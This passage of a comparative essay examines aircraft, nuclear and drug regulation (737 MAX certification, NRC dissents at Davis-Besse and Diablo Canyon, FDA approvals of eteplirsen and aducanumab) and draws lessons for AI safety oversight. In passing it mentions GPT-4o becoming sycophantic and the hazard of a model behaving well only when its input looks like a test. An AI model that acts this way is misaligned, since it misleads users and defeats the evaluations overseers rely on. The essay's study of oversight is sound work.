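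It is uncertain whether the MAX met every certification standard. The review team could not work out how Boeing had shown that the autopilot met one current standard, and asked the FAA to check compliance with others, including the one on stalls. Boeing also never assessed MCAS against an existing standard for designing cockpit systems around their users. Applying these standards better might therefore have exposed the problem without any broader judgement.

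Most of the aircraft did not match the approved design in one respect. An alert that was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet because of a software error. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines or the FAA. A simple check could find this fault, just as it could find the contractor platforms on which Anthropic's filters were not running. The case shows that a regulator can put too much trust in compliance and still fail to check it properly.

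### FAA specialists and their managers

The FAA at first kept control of safety documents covering MCAS, then handed that control to Boeing late in the process. In January 2017 it rejected one document as needing corrections and, at the same time, delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. When the FAA certified the aircraft two months later, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS design, although this is easier to see in hindsight, after two crashes.

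Most FAA specialists did not know enough about MCAS to object to it. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had overruled their technical staff on other issues.

One disagreement concerned the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. If an engine breaks apart, fragments can cut through an aircraft's controls, as they did in a 1989 crash in Iowa that killed 112 people. In 1997 the FAA had warned Boeing that new engines on the 737 would require another look at this danger. At least six specialists refused to endorse Boeing's argument that the MAX complied without a design change, and a safety review panel also recommended against it, but senior managers overruled them all. The cable played no part in either MAX crash, but engines break apart so rarely that this is little evidence that the managers were right.

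The other dispute, over the Boeing 787's lithium batteries, had a clearer outcome. During certification, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container, according to a former colleague's testimony. Managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's delegated staff, who found that the batteries complied without one. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container vented to the outside.

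The committee chose these examples to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how often FAA specialists are right when managers overrule them. Staff surveys suggest that the problem extended beyond these cases. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 49% of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason people did not report them. One employee complained that managers did not explain why they departed from experts' recommendations. A formal dissent procedure can correct this. At Boeing, 39% of the authorised representatives who answered a 2016 survey had perceived undue pressure.

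### What changed after the crashes

The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. In its conclusions, the FAA (2021) review of the redesigned aircraft listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new MCAS compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of the failures directly:

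- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail.
- The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the findings that depend on them.
- The FAA approves the company staff who act on its behalf, and managers face penalties for interfering with their work.

The FAA then issued two rules in 2024. One requires aircraft manufacturers to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards whether or not a standard covers them. The other updates the standard for assessing system failures, drawing on recommendations an advisory group had made about 20 years earlier. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to hurry this update.

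The Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. The 737 has no such system, because the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. When two further versions of the MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. The exemption may have been reasonable, since pilots who fly several versions of the 737 benefit from similar cockpits. But like Anthropic's changes to its thresholds, it relaxed a fixed rule just as the rule was about to affect a particular product.

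There is little evidence yet of how well the reforms work. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture. A month earlier, a plug filling an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. That was a manufacturing fault, so it did not test the new rules on certifying designs. The absence of another fault like MCAS is also little evidence that the rules work, because such faults are rare and manufacturers seldom bring out new airliners.

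### How far the comparison with AI goes

Aviation has far better safety standards than AI. They draw on decades of accident investigations and are the same for every manufacturer. Engineers know many of the ways sensors and engines fail, and can often estimate how frequently. The resulting safety record is excellent, with about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported. Anyone who uses the MAX to argue against fixed standards has to explain why many other aircraft that passed under similar standards have flown safely.

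AI safety frameworks are only a few years old, and nobody can credibly calculate that a model has a one-in-10-million chance of sabotaging its developer. If the FAA could mistake compliance for safety, a reader of an AI company's system card presumably can too. But AI experts also have less experience to draw on than aviation experts, so the weakness of AI tests is not automatically a reason to trust expert judgement more.

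A new aircraft has no service record. It would need to complete roughly 8 million flights without a fatal crash before its record alone could show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more dangerous than average. Certification therefore has to rely on standards and on experience with similar designs. Boeing relied on such experience mistakenly when it treated MCAS as familiar because the tanker already had a version of it. AI companies take a similar risk when they use experience from one model's public use to support the release of a more capable one.

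The MAX also failed where aviation most resembles AI, in software that acted without a pilot's command. That software, MCAS, was dangerous because of how it interacted with a sensor and with surprised pilots. Boeing assessed its parts separately, much as OpenAI found each change to GPT-4o beneficial before the combination made the model sycophantic. But investigators could explain MCAS completely, and Boeing could have tested it in advance by giving ordinary airline pilots a false sensor reading in a simulator. Researchers do not yet have an equally reliable experiment for some AI hazards, such as a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test.

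Most AI safety rules also lack an equivalent of the FAA's second finding. California's law, for example, does not require any official to find that a model has no unsafe features before its release. This requirement would let a regulator stop a model like Mythos Preview, which met its developer's written policy despite an obvious danger. The FAA already had such a power in 2017, but it was of little use because the engineers who had doubts about MCAS were not required to report them to anyone who could use that power.

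## US nuclear plants: Davis-Besse, Diablo Canyon and the recording of dissent

Unlike Boeing's engineers, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, have a formal way to take an objection to someone who can act on it. An employee who disagrees with an agency decision can file a written dissent, and a senior manager must answer it in writing.

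In two cases, the NRC let a plant keep running although some NRC staff thought it did not meet written requirements. At Davis-Besse, in Ohio, the owner later found a hole in the top of the reactor. At Diablo Canyon, in California, the dispute ended in a ruling against the inspector who had raised it, and no such discovery followed.

### Adequate protection

The NRC's task is to ensure "adequate protection of public health and safety", in the words of *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review of the Davis-Besse case by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The NRC promises only "reasonable assurance" of that protection. US law does not require the agency's safety standards to remove all risk, according to an older GAO report, so someone has to judge how much protection is adequate.

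The NRC turns much of that judgement into fixed requirements. For example, a plant's technical specifications (the operating limits attached to its licence) forbid any leak through the steel that holds in the reactor's pressurised cooling water. The NRC can order a plant to shut down if it clearly breaks an important requirement and clearly endangers the public. GAO counted only one such order against an operating plant in the NRC's first 28 years. The NRC issued it in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep.

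The agency also estimates how likely accidents are and concentrates on the equipment that matters most, an approach it calls risk-informed. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 combines this approach with fixed requirements when an owner wants to change the terms of its licence. Under the guide's five principles, the changed plant should:

1. meet the current regulations;
2. keep its defence in depth, meaning several separate barriers against a release of radiation;
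3. keep sufficient safety margins;
4. add little to the risk of an accident;
5. monitor the effects of the change.

The guide sets numerical bands for the fourth principle. The NRC would generally approve a change that raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core by less than one in a million. It would want more analysis for an increase of up to one in 100,000, and would normally refuse anything higher.

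NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the guide as telling owners to ensure "that all principles are met". But GAO found that the guidance did not explain how to apply the principles, whether any outranked the others, or what to do if a plant failed some.

### Davis-Besse: a shutdown order that the NRC never issued

Dozens of metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid of a reactor like the one at Davis-Besse. They hold the control rods that slow or stop the nuclear reaction. A crack along the length of a nozzle lets water leak out, but a crack around its circumference is more dangerous because the pressure inside the reactor could break the nozzle off and force it out of the lid, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

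In spring 2001 inspectors found large cracks of this second kind at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. That August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection meant shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002.

The NRC had good reason to think Davis-Besse was leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, FirstEnergy had not recently inspected all of Davis-Besse's nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. A leak would have violated the plant's technical specifications. But the agency decided it needed more direct proof to order a shutdown on those grounds, and getting that proof required shutting the reactor down, a situation GAO called a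 Catch-22.

Staff instead drafted an order on the grounds that a hazardous condition might exist. The NRC had no guidance written for that decision, so they borrowed the five principles from Regulatory Guide 1.174. In mid-September they reached these conclusions:

| Principle, as applied to Davis-Besse | Staff view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the rules on inspecting the reactor lid | Met | Staff later decided it was probably unmet, but GAO could not find out why |
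| Keeps its defence in depth | Not met | The inspection rules were too weak to confirm it |
| Keeps sufficient safety margins | Not met | The inspection rules were too weak to confirm it |
| Adds little to the risk of core damage | Not met | The estimate was close to an unacceptable level and very uncertain |
| Monitors the lid and nozzles | Not met | Inspectors did not have to remove insulation that hid some nozzles |

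At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the agency's commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to change the NRC's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted within days.

One NRC official dismissed the measures as "window dressing", since running the reactor at 598 rather than 605 degrees Fahrenheit for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. Staff thought the operator assigned under the plan would make a difference, but they learned after approving it that this person would also have other duties.

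FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February and inspected it in March. Leaking cooling water had left behind boric acid, which plants add to the water to help control the reaction, and the acid had corroded a pineapple-sized cavity through the six-inch steel lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still covered the hole. It was never designed to hold the pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant stayed shut for two years.

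### What the NRC's own numbers showed

The NRC estimated a one-in-50 chance per year that a nozzle would break and cause a loss of coolant. It used FirstEnergy's estimate that such an accident would have a one-in-370 chance of damaging the core. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of core damage of about one in 18,500 per year, more than five times the level at which the agency would normally refuse a licence change. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC put the risk at about one in 200,000, ten times the limit suggested in its guidance on relaxing technical specifications.

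The NRC (2004) told GAO that the annual figure should have been in the millionths, and that this was consistent with Regulatory Guide 1.174. Spreading the seven weeks' risk over a year gives a figure of about that size. Officials also argued that the situation was temporary and that the agency had accepted much higher risks at other plants. But when the NRC made the decision, it did not write down its reasons for accepting the risk.

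The more serious objection from GAO's outside experts was that the calculation left out corrosion of the lid. The NRC knew corrosion was possible. An internal memo in 1994 had concluded that leaking coolant could corrode a reactor lid, but would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength. Staff apparently assumed that escaping water would turn to steam and leave only harmless dry crystals. The experts also thought a proper uncertainty analysis would have shown that the estimate was of questionable value.

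The engineers who wanted an early inspection were worried about a nozzle breaking and had not predicted the cavity either. Their inspection would still have found it, because someone would have looked at the lid. A required inspection can find a hazard that neither the criteria nor the experts have identified. The cavity had been growing for years, so waiting seven weeks probably did little to enlarge it, but the reactor spent those weeks running with only the lining covering the cavity.

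Other fixed criteria had been falsely reassuring. The NRC's performance ratings for Davis-Besse had all been green, the best possible. Plants had to act when leakage from unknown sources exceeded one gallon per minute, but FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only about 0.025 gallons per minute.

### Did managers overrule the staff?

People disagree about whether this was an override. In Ideastream's 2002 radio report *Regulating the NRC*, a critic said that top regulators had overridden their engineers' safety concerns. A defender of the decision replied that managers had overridden nobody, and that the staff unanimously had no safety concerns about the plant continuing to run.

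GAO's findings fall between these accounts. When managers asked staff about the delay, some were concerned, but none said that the cracks were likely to be bad enough to eject a nozzle. One official told GAO that he had favoured a shutdown order because the data were not good enough to show that the risk was low. The disagreement was therefore about the burden of proof. The five principles required FirstEnergy to show that the plant was safe enough, but by late November staff who wanted a shutdown seem to have needed evidence that it was dangerous.

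The record is too thin to settle the question. NRC guidance called for enough detail to allow "proper scrutiny" by outside agencies, yet the NRC kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision. GAO found no formal analysis of how FirstEnergy's offer would help the plant meet the principles. The NRC promised the company an assessment soon but sent it a year later, after the cavity had become public. The four-page assessment did not fully explain how the plant had met the principles. In it, the NRC reasoned that protection would be adequate if a nozzle was unlikely to fail.

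In a briefing after the decision, NRC staff told the commissioners' assistants that four of the five principles "were not explicitly met" but that the plant could keep running. Lochbaum (2004), a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted the NRC Inspector General's account of this briefing to a Senate committee. The Inspector General also concluded that the NRC had acted largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found nothing in the files to support either side.

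GAO could not say whether the decision had been reasonable. It recommended specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, but the NRC replied that its existing guidance was enough.

### Diablo Canyon: outside the licence, or safe enough?

The dispute at Diablo Canyon was about earthquakes. Geologists discovered the Shoreline fault, 600 metres from the plant, in 2008. In 2011 the owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), sent the NRC a new study of this fault and two others nearby. According to the NRC's notes on the study, the strongest shaking that the Shoreline and Los Osos faults could each cause at the plant was 0.6g (0.6 times the acceleration due to gravity), and the San Luis Bay fault could cause 0.7g.

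Michael Peck was then the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon. In his dissent, the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion*, he pointed out that all three faults could shake the plant much harder than its safe shutdown earthquake, the shaking it must be designed to survive and still shut down safely. Peck concluded that the plant was operating outside its design basis, the conditions its licence assumes, and that the NRC was not following its own regulations. He wanted the plant to close while PG&E applied to amend the licence, according to New Times, a local newspaper.

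Peck argued that a plant outside its design basis has lost some of its safety margin, whether or not anyone can show a present danger. He did not claim that the plant was about to fail, and a summary of the dissent in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo’s Former Inspector Explains* mentions no immediate or significant safety issue.

PG&E compared the new faults with the Hosgri earthquake, a more demanding case that engineers had already studied for the plant. Using the highest values from all three faults, it found that earthquakes on them would affect the plant less than Hosgri would. The NRC agreed that Diablo Canyon could withstand an earthquake on the Shoreline fault. In its report rebutting Peck, the NRC argued that there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method" for the new information, the Santa Barbara Independent reported.

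The two sides could therefore agree about the shaking and still disagree about the licence. The shaking from the new faults exceeded the limit set by the safe shutdown earthquake but not the one set by the Hosgri study, so compliance depended on whether the Hosgri study was also an acceptable standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* gives some support to Peck's reading. In October 2011 PG&E itself asked the NRC to amend the licence to approve its handling of the Shoreline fault. Internal documents the group obtained indicate that NRC reviewers found the request unacceptable and planned to reject it.

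Peck first objected in 2012, then filed the formal dissent in July 2013. A review panel ruled against him, and in September 2014 so did the NRC's most senior staff official, the executive director for operations. Emails released by the NRC (2014) show staff hurrying to put the case file online on the morning of 10 September because they expected public interest. Peck later wrote in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (2014) that the agency had "carefully considered" the recommendations.

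### The same kind of override, with different results

Both plants were "failed but trusted" cases, at least according to the staff who objected. The NRC put its judgement that a plant was safe ahead of a strict reading of the requirements. At Davis-Besse, an inspection soon showed that the plant was in much worse condition than anyone had assumed. Nothing comparable has tested the judgement on Diablo Canyon. An earthquake strong enough to do so may not happen in the plant's lifetime, so years without damage are weak evidence that the NRC was right.

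The better reason to trust the Diablo Canyon decision is that the NRC had measurements of the faults and an earlier study of stronger shaking when it made the decision. At Davis-Besse, it lacked the most important evidence, an inspection of the reactor lid, and its own risk estimate was above the usual limits. Overriding dissent is easier to defend when the people doing it have examined the hazard that worries their critics.

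Outsiders can also follow the Diablo Canyon argument, because Peck's reasons and the agency's answers are in a public file. The file is close to a full dissent record, much like METR's graded reviews of Anthropic's reports, except that Peck worked for the agency he was criticising. A good record lets other people check the reasoning before an accident happens, though it doesn't make the decision correct.

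### How a dissent works

A formal dissent at the NRC is called a differing professional opinion. The NRC (2023) set out the procedure in a directive of July 2023:

1. **Talk first.** Employees normally raise the matter with their managers before filing anything.
2. **File.** The employee completes a form that explains the agency's position, the disagreement, the likely consequences and possible alternatives. The employee can suggest panel members, or stay confidential by filing through a manager.
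3. **Screening.** A programme manager decides within about ten working days whether to accept the case, and may try to settle it informally.
4. **Panel.** Normally three people with relevant expertise review the case, including one from the employee's list if there is one. The chair can't be the employee's supervisor, and members should not have helped form the disputed position if the agency can avoid it. They agree a summary of the issues with the employee and aim to report within 75 working days.
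5. **Decision.** A senior manager considers the report and explains the decision in writing, ideally within 30 working days. The panel's advice isn't binding.
6. **Appeal.** An employee has 15 working days to appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, whose decision is final. Contractors can file a dissent but can't appeal.
7. **Publication.** When the case closes, the employee says whether the file should be public. Management then decides what to release. The agency keeps the file for 30 years.

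The decision is the weakest step, because the manager who makes it normally runs the office that produced the disputed position. The panel provides some independence, and a manager who rejects its advice has to explain why in writing. An appeal takes the case out of that office but doesn't require a new panel.

Employees can use this procedure only after the agency has settled its position. While a document is still in draft, they can use the non-concurrence process, in which a reviewer declines to agree to the document and gives reasons. Managers must consider the objection before issuing the document. An employee who loses at that stage can file a differing professional opinion later, as Peck did.

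Non-concurrence is more useful than a differing professional opinion for urgent decisions because of its timing. In 2023 the target for deciding a differing professional opinion was 135 working days, or about six months, and Peck's case took nearly 14 months including the appeal. The Davis-Besse dispute was over a delay of seven weeks. Managers can act immediately on a dissent that raises an urgent danger, but if they had not done so at Davis-Besse, the plant would have shut down long before a panel reported.

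NASA has a similar procedure, which it strengthened after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Employees can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts, their positions and their reasons, and take the dispute to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to the head of the agency. The NRC uses a panel, whereas NASA relies on this escalation and on engineering and safety officials outside the project's chain of command. Contractors do much of NASA's work, and GAO has warned that the agency's guidance is unclear about when contractor employees have legal protection from reprisal.

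### Whether staff use these routes

Formal dissent at the NRC is rare. An NRC chart of non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 has a scale that stops at 25 a year, and the agency had about 2,900 employees in 2004. The low numbers could mean that informal talks settle most disagreements, as the NRC intends, or that people are afraid to file.

There is good evidence that staff feared the consequences of dissent. In a survey of those who had formally objected, three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work and a quarter thought they had missed promotions, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Some of the poor reviews may have had other causes, but the Inspector General's office substantiated several of the complaints.

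Staff who have never objected also seem wary of doing so. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites surveys in which only 15% of NRC employees would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53% thought their colleagues would not use non-concurrence. In 2015, 13% said fear of reprisal would stop them disclosing a suspected violation of the law. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety and chose figures that support its case. It also points out that the NRC has intervened at power plants where fewer workers reported fear of reprisal.

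Renee Pedersen, who had run both dissent programmes for years, wrote a 100-page study of reprisal that circulated inside the NRC in January 2018. Lochbaum (2018) obtained the study through a records request and publicised it in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. Under the 2023 directive, which drew on the study, managers or colleagues who retaliate may face discipline.

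It is less clear how often dissent changes a decision. Only 32% of the objectors in the 2014 survey thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. Peck thought it had considered his, but his objection still didn't prevail. Dissent can matter even when it doesn't change the decision, because the NRC's procedures call for staff to tell the commissioners about significant disagreements. For instance, in one paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff described a colleague's non-concurrence and their evaluation of the issue.

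The NRC is now under pressure to resolve dissents faster. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended quicker decisions and more ways to settle a case before it reaches senior managers. In March 2026 the NRC revised its procedures to cut the time each dissent takes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A faster answer would make dissent more useful in a case like Davis-Besse, provided the panel still has time to investigate. But settling more cases informally could leave outsiders with fewer records, because the NRC does not publish a dissent that an employee withdraws.

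The revised procedure came out while the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook under a presidential order. The rewrite covers 47 regulations and includes a plan to replace the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which takes judgement to apply, with defined thresholds. In September 2026 two senior Democrats in Congress asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion that staff had filed on the changes, along with management's replies. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they also asked how the NRC would show that the new rules still provided adequate protection, and what results would make it restore a requirement it had removed.

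## US drug approval: officials who overruled their reviewers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold in the United States, has a formal process for staff who disagree with a decision. In 2016 a senior reviewer used it to challenge the approval of eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease in boys, and the FDA published the memos from both sides. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its outside advisers had rejected the evidence that it worked. The FDA approved both drugs on the condition that each maker run another trial to confirm the benefit.

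### What a drug has to show

Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled trials that a drug works. The FDA typically expects two trials, each with a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if the drug did nothing. Half of those chance results would make the drug look harmful, so a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial and a one-in-1,600 chance in both. The FDA can also accept a single trial with supporting evidence.

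Some drugs' benefits take years to appear, so in 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval for serious diseases. A company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement or physical sign that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives. For example, high cholesterol is a surrogate for heart disease. The drug's effect on the surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and if it is uncertain whether it does, the company must study the drug further after approval.

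Accelerated approval still requires substantial evidence from trials that the drug changes the surrogate, such as cholesterol. Only the link between that change and a benefit to patients, such as fewer heart attacks, can remain uncertain. No regulation defines when a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, so officials have to judge this for each drug.

### Why researchers choose the measure first

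Before a trial starts, researchers name its primary endpoint, the main outcome by which they will judge whether the drug succeeded. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever came out best. If they tested a useless drug on 20 unrelated measures, each with a 2.5% chance of a falsely good result, the chance of at least one apparent success would be about 40%.

Choosing which trial to count after seeing the results causes the same problem. A company that ran two trials of a useless drug and counted only the better one would have about a one-in-20 chance of success, compared with one in 1,600 if both trials had to succeed.

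AI developers have this freedom when they change a threshold after testing a model, as Anthropic did in May 2026 with its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The new wording may be better, but a drug company that changed its primary endpoint after a trial would have trouble persuading the FDA to accept the result.

### Eteplirsen: a trial with 12 boys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one in 3,600 boys. Patients with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting, and they gradually lose the ability to walk and then to breathe. In 2016 the FDA had not yet approved any drug specifically for the disease. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, was meant to help muscle cells produce a shortened form of dystrophin in the roughly 13% of patients with a suitable mutation.

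The main trial of eteplirsen had 12 boys. Four received a low dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo, and after 24 weeks they all received the drug. The primary endpoint was the change in how far they could walk in six minutes, and the drug had no demonstrable effect on it at 24 or 48 weeks. After about three and a half years, the FDA's reviewers could not distinguish the boys' decline from that of untreated patients.

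A 2013 paper and a Sarepta press release claimed a large rise in dystrophin, which raised families' hopes. The FDA later found the measurements unreliable. Measured with a better method, muscle samples taken after 180 weeks contained an average of 0.93% of the normal amount, including any dystrophin the boys were already making before treatment.

The FDA put the evidence to an advisory committee of outside experts and patient representatives on 25 April 2016. The committee voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results did not provide substantial evidence of a benefit. It also voted 7–6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favour came from the consumer representative and two patient representatives.

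The agency then asked Sarepta for samples from a second, unfinished trial. In 12 boys with usable results, dystrophin had risen after 48 weeks by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal amount, depending on how Sarepta treated values too low to measure. Everyone at the FDA agreed that the rise was real, but they disagreed about whether such a small rise could help anyone.

The reviewers unanimously recommended against approval. Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the review, agreed with them, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's whole drug centre, disagreed.

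| Question | Unger | Woodcock |
|---|---|---|
| How much dystrophin would help? | Nobody knew the minimum, but probably about 10% of normal | There was no proven threshold, and small amounts could matter |
| Did boys with more dystrophin do better? | The data showed no reliable link | Yes, on one scale of movement |
| What harm could the wrong decision do? | Approval could bring infections from the drips, false hope and weaker standards for later drugs | Refusal could deny dying patients a drug that worked |

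Unger compared the rise to clearing a thirty-second of an inch from ten inches of snow. He also considered counting how many boys had responded, but any cut-off for a response would have been arbitrary. Four of the 12 boys gained more than 0.25% of the normal amount, one gained more than 1%, and none gained 10%. Someone who chose the cut-off after seeing these figures could make the drug look moderately successful or useless.

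Woodcock's evidence from the movement scale had a similar weakness. The walking test had shown no strong link with dystrophin, so she tried a scale that combined several activities, reasoning that this would average out some of the noise. The idea was worth testing in a new trial, but she chose the analysis after the results were in, and it covered only nine boys.

Her argument about the two kinds of mistake was stronger. She told the committee that regulators work hard to avoid approving drugs that don't work but often give little thought to rejecting ones that do. Unger agreed that keeping a boy walking for another six months would be a real benefit, but he saw no evidence linking a 0.3% rise in dystrophin to a benefit of that size.

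Unger also proposed a compromise. Sarepta could randomly assign boys in its unfinished trial to the existing dose or a much higher one, and supply the drug to other patients at cost in the meantime. Woodcock also wanted higher doses tested, but feared that without an approval Sarepta would run out of money to develop eteplirsen and similar drugs. She said the company "needed to be capitalized". Sarepta's finances were a real concern for patients, but had no bearing on whether the drug met the standard.

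### An appeal that never settled the science

Woodcock had leaned towards approval since 2014. On 4 May 2016 she told the reviewers she intended to approve the drug, before she had seen drafts of their final reviews. She signed her decision on 14 July, and Unger appealed four days later.

The appeal went to a board chaired by the FDA's acting chief scientist. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) reported the board's findings to the commissioner, Robert Califf. Unlike a dissent panel at the NRC, the board could examine only the process. It found that Unger had had an adequate chance to make his case and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence, so it did not recommend sending the decision back.

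The board was still uneasy. Several reviewers had stopped offering substantive criticism because they thought Woodcock had made up her mind. No one else had formally reviewed Unger's scientific argument, and Woodcock had in effect settled the dispute in her own favour. The board urged Califf to review the science himself or appoint an expert panel. Borio added a personal assessment that the data did not support approval.

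On 16 September, Califf deferred to Woodcock, saying that he lacked the technical expertise, according to Citeline's *Exondys Approval*. BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016) reports his later explanation that he did not think a political appointee should decide on individual products. He also found that Woodcock had not given in to pressure from patients or the public, BioPharma Dive reported. The FDA approved the drug on 19 September, according to its *Approval Package* (2016).

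Califf had a good reason for not deciding the question himself, but it did not justify refusing a panel, because independent experts could have examined the science without any political appointee taking part. As there was no panel, the official whose judgement was in dispute made the final decision.

The published file is still an unusually full record of dissent. Outsiders can check the individual measurements, follow both arguments and see where the process went wrong. Anthropic published far less about its staff's dispute over the misalignment rating in August 2026.

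### Aducanumab: two trials that disagreed

Aducanumab, made by Biogen, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two trials of nearly identical design, each with about 1,600 people. In March 2019 it stopped both because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. The fuller data later showed that people on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo in one trial and 2% more in the other.

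The FDA took these results to the same advisory committee in November 2020. It asked whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, given the results of the other trial. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, on different grounds. Both trials had clearly shown that the drug reduced amyloid, and the agency now accepted this as a surrogate reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It had told the committee that it was not using amyloid as a surrogate, so the members never voted on that basis for approval. In slides for the eteplirsen meeting, the FDA had warned that accelerated approval "cannot be used to compensate for weak or inconsistent clinical findings".

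Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, said it might be the worst FDA approval he could remember, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*.

Staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce spent 18 months investigating the approval of aducanumab (Aduhelm). *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022) describes an atypical review, in which the FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the advisers and the agency failed to record some of its contacts with the company. The FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval in about three weeks. The investigators called the process "rife with irregularities", Fortune (2022) reported. Biogen pointed out that an internal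 FDA review had found its early contacts with the agency appropriate, according to HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm*. The FDA said it had already started making changes. In January 2025 the US health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including eteplirsen and aducanumab.

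Few people took aducanumab, partly because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial. It said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

Lecanemab, a later drug that also removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial. This makes the FDA's reliance on amyloid removal look more reasonable than it did in 2021, but it doesn't show that aducanumab worked. Because aducanumab's confirmatory trial was abandoned, there may never be a clear answer.

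### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Disputes like these are uncommon. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. For votes on whether to approve a new drug, they found:

| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
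| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. The FDA eventually approved almost all the drugs that committees voted for and a third of those they voted against. The median time to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, so companies often had time to produce new evidence after a negative vote. The FDA rarely asked a committee to review that evidence.

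The FDA approved both eteplirsen and aducanumab within about seven months of a negative advisory committee vote, which is rare. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), which covers 2008 to 2015, found that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA tended to be less willing to approve a product.

High agreement doesn't prove that the advisers influence decisions. The FDA chooses which drugs to send them and writes the questions, and the advisers may reach the same view as its staff independently. Kesselheim, who co-wrote the 2023 study, had resigned over aducanumab, but the study's counts come from public records and can be checked.

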